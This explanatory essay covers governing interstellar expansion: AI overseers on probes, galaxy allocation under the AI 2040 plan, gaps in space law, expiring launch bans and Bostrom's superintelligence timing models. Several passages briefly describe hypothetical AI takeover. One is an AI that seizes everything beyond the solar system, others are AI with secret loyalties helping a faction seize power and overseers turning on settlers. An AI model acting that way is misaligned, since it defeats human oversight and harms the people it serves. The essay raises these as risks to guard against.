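An overseer would have to notice people building superweapons, preparing spacecraft or tampering with its controls. Forethought thinks the overseer might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system, but hopes it wouldn't have to monitor individuals. The smaller a dangerous project can be, the less privacy people would have, and even a small part of a Dyson swarm could power a launch.

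The ban on suffering is more intrusive. By Bostrom's figures, someone with a millionth of one star's computing power could run 10¹⁹ human minds, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. A computer running suffering minds might look like any other from the outside, so the overseer would have to inspect the minds running on people's computers.

Forethought would enforce rules more strictly where violations are more dangerous. Overseers could tolerate a few people not paying galactic taxes, but would have to stop every experiment that might trigger vacuum decay. They might also switch themselves off once expansion had isolated the galaxies from one another. If most lives come after that, as they would if civilizations saved their energy for a colder universe, few people would ever live under surveillance. But nothing would then prevent astronomical suffering. An overseer that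 stayed on only to enforce the ban on suffering would still have to do the most intrusive part of its work.

The hardest problem is making sure an AI powerful enough to control a colony enforces only the narrow code. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such surveillance, because a tool for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually build AI systems with provably limited powers, and says it would probably oppose the proposal if they can't.

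A proof would show that the overseer follows its specification. Designers can specify "no probe leaves without a copy of the overseer" in terms of objects and trajectories, but "no astronomical suffering" requires a theory of which systems can suffer and how much. If that theory is wrong, an overseer that provably follows its specification could still destroy happy minds or permit the suffering it was built to prevent.

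Forethought's condition is stricter than a simple comparison of risks would require. Suppose there is a 25% chance that vacuum decay is possible, as Binder estimates, and that if it is, some colony will eventually trigger it and destroy everything. Unsupervised settlement then has a 75% chance of lasting. Overseers that always prevented the disaster, but had a 20% chance of turning on the settlers everywhere, would raise that to 80%. It would still be foolish to launch with them if more work could make them safer. If waiting carried a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe each year, reducing the 20% to 10% would justify almost 120,000 years of delay.

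### The space plan in *AI 2040*

Forethought took its proposal from a passing suggestion in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and colleagues. The scenario, published in July 2026, describes and recommends a future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved the space material out of the main text because they feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

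In this plan, superintelligent AIs first solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved and predict what they can about the future. Delegates with AI advisers then negotiate a treaty about space. Everyone receives a tradable claim worth, on average, about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly two galaxies. The supplement discusses making people wait before they sell, and releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. It also considers using markets and votes to decide which actions to prohibit. It suggests putting an overseer on each probe to stop colonists from taking resources that belong to someone else. Forethought argues that none of the plan's ways of choosing prohibitions could work without a way to enforce the results everywhere.

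The ban on torture and slavery raises the earlier question of why AIs able to define these terms couldn't settle the rest of ethics first. To define torture, the AIs would have to work out what makes an experience bad and whether a painful experience can be acceptable if a very good life depends on it. The authors said they wanted to show what a concrete answer might look like, and hoped that people would make progress in philosophy during the years of working with AIs of roughly human ability.

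The objection is strong if the prohibitions have to be exact. But a treaty could draw them more broadly than necessary and forbid doubtful cases until somebody understands them better. This would rule out some good lives, but it would require much less philosophy. It would also leave the delegates something to negotiate even if the AIs were excellent philosophers, because people may still want different things after every solvable question is answered.

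### Whether today's inequality would become permanent

Critics also object to letting people sell their claims. Whoever is rich when superintelligence arrives could buy up other people's galaxies, which would leave a permanent underclass, although its members would be rich by 2026 standards. The inequality could affect lifespans as well as luxuries, because a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one and could support a life a thousand times as long. The critics compare the plan to Russia's privatization in the 1990s, when many citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control.

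A reader of *AI 2040* doubted that there was enough money on Earth to persuade most people to sell their galaxies. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, so even if their owners spent everything, they could pay only about $25,000 per galaxy. Few people in the scenario would need that money, because every citizen receives a yearly payment that reaches $1.6 million by 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. But people who don't care about distant galaxies might still sell cheaply, and economic growth would give the rich more to spend.

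One alternative is to forbid sales, just as the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery. That would protect careless owners, but it would also prevent the trades between people with different values that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for. Another is to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and decide later about each further 1,000-light-year shell. People might then copy themselves to claim more in later rounds, unless the rules counted all of a person's copies as one person. It would also take more than 16 million rounds to allocate all the reachable galaxies.

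*On owning galaxies* rejects the assumption that property rights will survive superintelligence, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. Overseers are an attempt to preserve those rights. If they work, they will protect an unfair division of galaxies as reliably as a fair one, and people with few galaxies won't be able to change the division by force. The treaty would therefore need a lawful way to redistribute galaxies. Delegates would have to write it before launch, when the people with the most to lose from redistribution may also have the most bargaining power.

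## Temporary limits on expansion and the choices facing AI developers now

A treaty dividing the galaxies would take years of bargaining and much philosophical work, far more than a law that only postpones the question. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests a clause that governments could add to any new space law or treaty, making travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement. A variant would let spacecraft leave if inspectors had verified that their mission was scientific and not meant to acquire resources. He thinks an advocate might get such a clause adopted without much pushback.

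The science exception would need careful drafting, because inspectors can't observe a craft's purpose, and a 30-gram replicator would fit inside almost any scientific instrument. It would be safer to base the exception on whether the craft can copy itself, since a telescope that can't build anything couldn't be used to settle a galaxy, whatever its owners intend.

### Triggers and expiry dates

MacAskill also suggests rules that would take effect only if a specified event occurs. One such event is an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI. Another is the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

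The second trigger may be closer than it sounds, depending on what counts towards it. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion. World output is somewhat above $110 trillion a year, so the space economy may already be a third of the way to 1%, mostly because of satellites. A Morgan Stanley forecast quoted in the profile would bring it close to the threshold by 2040, without any asteroid mining. A trigger based on energy collected or material processed away from Earth would more closely track the ability to launch.

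Other rules would expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. These came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

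He adds that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years. If the world's computing doubled every year, a law set to expire after 20 times the first year's computation would last a little over four years. This kind of limit makes sense if people use the computation to work out what to do with the galaxies, but not if they use it for advertising or to beat a rival.

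An expiry date is also riskier for a launch ban than for most laws. A parliament can reinstate a mining tax that lapses by accident, but if a launch ban lapses, somebody may send a probe before it is renewed. A long reflection would also need many renewals. A ban that came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 95% chance of passing each time, would have only about an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A ban that continued until everyone agreed to end it would avoid this problem, but it would give a small group the permanent veto that Hanson feared. One compromise is to let a majority end the ban, with several years' notice before anyone may launch.

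### What present law leaves open

*United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (United Nations, 2002) contains the main texts of space law. None of them has a rule written for interstellar settlement.

| Text | Who accepts it | Owning resources | Beyond the solar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | All the main space powers | No national appropriation of celestial bodies; no rule on extracted material | Applies, but with no special rule |
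| Moon Agreement, 1979 | None of the biggest space powers | Nobody may own resources still in place | Doesn't apply |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | 77 countries, as a political commitment | Extraction is not inherently appropriation | Not the subject |
| US law of 2015 | Binds and protects US citizens and companies | Private rights to resources they obtain | No special rule |

Suppose a company sends a self-copying probe to an asteroid near Alpha Centauri. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty allows all states to use outer space freely, but Article II bars nations from appropriating a celestial body, even "by means of use or occupation". Under Article VIII, owners keep anything they build on a celestial body. If the probe turned the whole asteroid into factories, the company would own the factories, and nothing else of the asteroid would remain. Lawyers have not settled how much use amounts to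 appropriation, or which private uses would break the treaty. A 2025 law article by Boamah lists the legal status of space resources among the basic questions on which there is no consensus.

The treaty may already restrict such a probe in another way. Article VI requires governments to authorize what their companies do in space and to exercise "continuing supervision". A government would wait more than eight years for a reply to a signal sent to a probe at Alpha Centauri, and it could never get a reply from a probe in most reachable galaxies. Lawyers could argue that Article VI therefore prohibits launching a probe that no government can supervise. The drafters weren't thinking of other galaxies, and no court has tested this reading.

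The parties to the Moon Agreement committed to setting up an international system for managing resources once mining was "about to become feasible". But the agreement covers only the solar system, and the countries most likely to mine there did not join it.

Countries have since made their own rules. NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) sets out principles for the civil use of the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, with a section on resources. In October 2026, Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). China and Russia have announced a rival lunar programme with its own framework, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that protect space miners' property. The Council on Foreign Relations is worried that the new US space policy, which is meant to attract another $50 billion of investment by 2028,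 doesn't mention the international rules.

Even a perfectly written limit on expansion would be easy to escape if it were added to the Outer Space Treaty. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, and any party can withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice and then launch legally.

### Why these rules might matter soon

80,000 Hours notes that the highest-stakes scenarios, in which probes settle space rapidly, probably involve advanced AI. Once AI systems can do research and engineering without human help, the time between the first asteroid mine and the first interstellar launcher might be decades or less. Diplomats would then have only a few years to write rules they hadn't previously thought worth discussing.

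Control over the solar system's resources could also determine who can launch interstellar probes. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and MacAskill warns that a country or company that captured enough of it could outgrow everyone else without using force. With today's industry, nobody could launch a fast probe in secret, because it would take too much energy. A 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed, like the fusion design in *Eternity in six hours*, carries about 9 × 10^20 joules, roughly one and a half times what humanity uses in a year. A limit on solar collectors in space would therefore also limit interstellar probes, and inspectors could check it with telescopes. Neither the limit nor the difficulty of hiding a launch would hold once somebody had built even a small part of a Dyson swarm.

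Early rules sometimes last. An 80,000 Hours profile compares them to the US Constitution, which has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. The profile also suggests that governments might find it easier to agree about distant stars than about asteroid mining. A government that doubts it will exist in a thousand years gives up little by making concessions about Andromeda, and it can use its vote to show goodwill. However, if governments accept rules because nothing is at stake, they might drop them when that changes.

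AI developers may influence the decision without mentioning space. MacAskill expects leaders to rely heavily on AI advice during an intelligence explosion. An adviser that serves only its user's narrow interests might help a president claim the galaxies, while one with good moral character might push back. The AI's values would matter even more if people lost control. He imagines an AI that cares somewhat about humanity, leaves people a flourishing society on Earth and takes everything outside the solar system for itself. What it built there would depend on the values its developers gave it, deliberately or by accident.

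### Why later powers might ignore them

An AI able to design a fleet of intergalactic probes would probably also be far better than people at law and diplomacy. A friendly AI could quickly write better space treaties than ours, while an unfriendly one would have no reason to obey the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. A country that dominated the world after an intelligence explosion could also ignore the treaty, since nobody could make it comply.

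80,000 Hours calls this problem "washout" and acknowledges that it greatly weakens the case for working on space governance now. The organization rates the field as only "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, and says shaping AI may be much more pressing. Between 400 and 500 people work directly on space governance, but 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than five study it with the very long term in mind.

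Suppose a clause written today has a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving until the first launch and, if it survives, would raise the value of the future by 1% of the maximum possible. Its expected value is then a hundred-thousandth of that maximum. At Ord's loss rate, a delay of 50,000 years would lose the same amount. But if the same people could instead reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000, and the future were certain to go well without one, they would achieve ten times as much.

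The people or machines in charge later may build on existing law, contrary to what the argument about washout assumes. If several countries come through an intelligence explosion with comparable power, they will need a starting point for negotiations, and an existing rule that nobody owns the stars is an obvious one. Early law is most likely to matter in that situation, and least likely to matter if a single AI or government has taken over.

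Writing rules too early is also risky. We may have much better ideas about governing space in thirty years, and a bad treaty might be hard to undo. This counts against a detailed plan for dividing the galaxies, but much less against a short clause that postpones the division and expires unless renewed.

### Delaying AI and delaying a launch

A government can forbid interstellar probes without delaying AI research. But delaying AI would also delay expansion, because probes that can build industry at another star probably need advanced AI.

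Delaying AI would harm different people from delaying expansion into space. At today's death rate, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay of AI, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. If a civilization developed AI, cured ageing and then banned launches for ten years, it would lose the chance to reach about 30 galaxies, but hardly anyone would die because of the ban.

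Part of the astronomical waste argument also applies to AI. For someone who counts every possible future life equally, even a small reduction in extinction risk outweighs the galaxies lost in ten years. The hazard rate matters here too. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a one-in-1,000 chance of ending civilization each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so it lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

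What doesn't carry over is the assumption that only the distant future is at stake. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets that future aside and asks what would be best for people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, developing it now lengthens the average life when

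(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below 97%. It is a comparison with never building superintelligence, and most people who favour a delay want to build it later and more safely. Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Let D₀ be the chance of disaster today, k the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate now and m₁ the death rate afterwards. The best wait in years is

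t = (1/k) · ln[D₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It is worth waiting as long as another year of research prevents more deaths from AI than ordinary causes bring about in that year.

Someone who cares about the whole future would stop waiting at a different point, when another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by less than the yearly risk from other dangers. The table compares the two, assuming that research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, that other dangers have a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, and that safe superintelligence would end those other dangers.

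| Chance of disaster if AI arrives today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

Receding galaxies have no visible effect on either column. The columns differ because a person who dies next year is a total loss on the first view and a very small one on the second. Even the longest wait in the table is decades, whereas reflection before a launch might last thousands of years, because the hazard rate would be much lower once the dangers of new technology are under control.

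Bostrom also finds that the best wait is longer if ordinary medicine makes progress first. If death rates had already fallen to the level he expects after superintelligence, people who discounted the future only a little would often wait a long time for AI to become safe.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But in a preface to the online version, Bostrom emphasizes that other important factors would affect which date is best overall, and that he left out the analysis for future generations. That omission matters a great deal here, as the table's last column suggests.

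### When a pause helps most

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is usually to move quickly until developers can build AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers learn most about safety once they can study the real system, and the easiest discoveries come early. An AI developer ahead of its rivals could use its lead to pause like this without any new law.

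The same approach partly suits interstellar probes. Engineers could build them inside the solar system, test whether they obey recall orders there, and look for flaws in their instructions. These tests would improve the probes but would not improve the moral judgement behind them.

Bostrom also lists ways an AI pause could go wrong. Work might move underground or into military programmes, enforcement might lead to totalitarian control, and a brief moratorium might become permanent. A launch ban shares the last two dangers, but it is easier to verify at first because it concerns large machines in space instead of software. MacAskill similarly expects AI software progress to be much harder to regulate than power stations and chip factories.

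If AI research pauses while chips keep improving, AI capabilities may jump suddenly and dangerously when the pause ends. Probes that improved during a launch ban would reach more galaxies, which is a benefit. But if several rivals had launchers ready when the ban ended, they might all launch at once, with little time to check the instructions on each other's probes.

### Why *AI 2040* recommends a decade

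In *AI 2040*, governments hold back superintelligence for ten years. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay gives society more time to prepare. Thomas Larsen, another author, wants the change to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The plan described in Astral Codex Ten tries to avoid most of the medical losses from slowing AI down. The United States and China would let AI improve until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human minds. In guarded data centres, those systems would work on curing diseases and on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scott Alexander hopes for a cancer cure by 2035. Bostrom is less optimistic about medical progress before superintelligence, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then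 reach billions of people. If he is right, a ten-year slowdown would lead to many more deaths than Alexander expects.

In the scenario, waiting much longer is risky because the agreement could fail. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the two countries let the last one expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips. By the scenario's calculations, a government would need more than a decade to build a dangerous lead with those chips, which is a reason to finish the work before then. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI.

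These reasons give little support to hurrying into space. Alexander thinks that once trustworthy AIs control the most dangerous weapons, people could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs advised it, since ageing would probably be cured by then. The same AIs could monitor the launchers. But the record of arms control suggests that ordinary governments would struggle to maintain a launch ban for centuries.

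People who favour delaying AI still disagree about how long the delay should be. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that a longer halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, is a serious proposal and might be better than the main plan. The choice between the two plans depends on how hard alignment is and how long governments can cooperate, and almost not at all on questions about expanding into space.

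### Steps that make sense either way

A government can avoid granting space resources permanently even if it doubts that anyone will leave the solar system this century. It could license a company to take a fixed amount of metal from an asteroid within 20 years, and let the company own what it extracts but never the asteroid. 80,000 Hours warns that nobody will invest if they have to share everything they find, so the licence has to let the company keep enough of what it extracts to make investing worthwhile. The limit on quantity matters as much as the time limit, because a company with self-copying machines could use up an asteroid long before its licence ran out.

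Governments could also require any uncrewed craft that leaves the solar system to receive and act on messages from Earth, as the same profile suggests. For a scientific probe, this would add little to the equipment it needs anyway. For a settlement probe, it would leave some chance of correcting a mistake, provided that the builders could also prevent the probe from acting on forged orders.

AI developers can keep their systems open to revision by not training a model to hold a fixed view of how the galaxies should be used, and by making sure people can inspect, retrain and switch off the model. People worried only about accidents in the next five years want this too. But whoever controls such a system could revise it for their own ends. MacAskill warns that AI with secret loyalties, or with loyalty to one leader, could help a small group seize power. Developers would therefore need safeguards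 against a single executive or official changing a system alone, and governments could buy military AI from more than one company.

Expiry dates would also help in AI law. MacAskill thinks we don't yet know enough to make permanent decisions about AI rights, the use of space, or the institutions that might run an international AI project. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends requiring major new institutions to be reauthorized after a set period.

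For those who think nearly all effort should go to AI safety, these measures have the advantage of requiring little work. Adding a renewal date to a mining bill would occupy a few lawyers for some weeks and wouldn't take any researchers away from alignment. A campaign for a full constitution of the galaxies would be harder to justify today, because it would need many of the same diplomats who might otherwise negotiate limits on AI.
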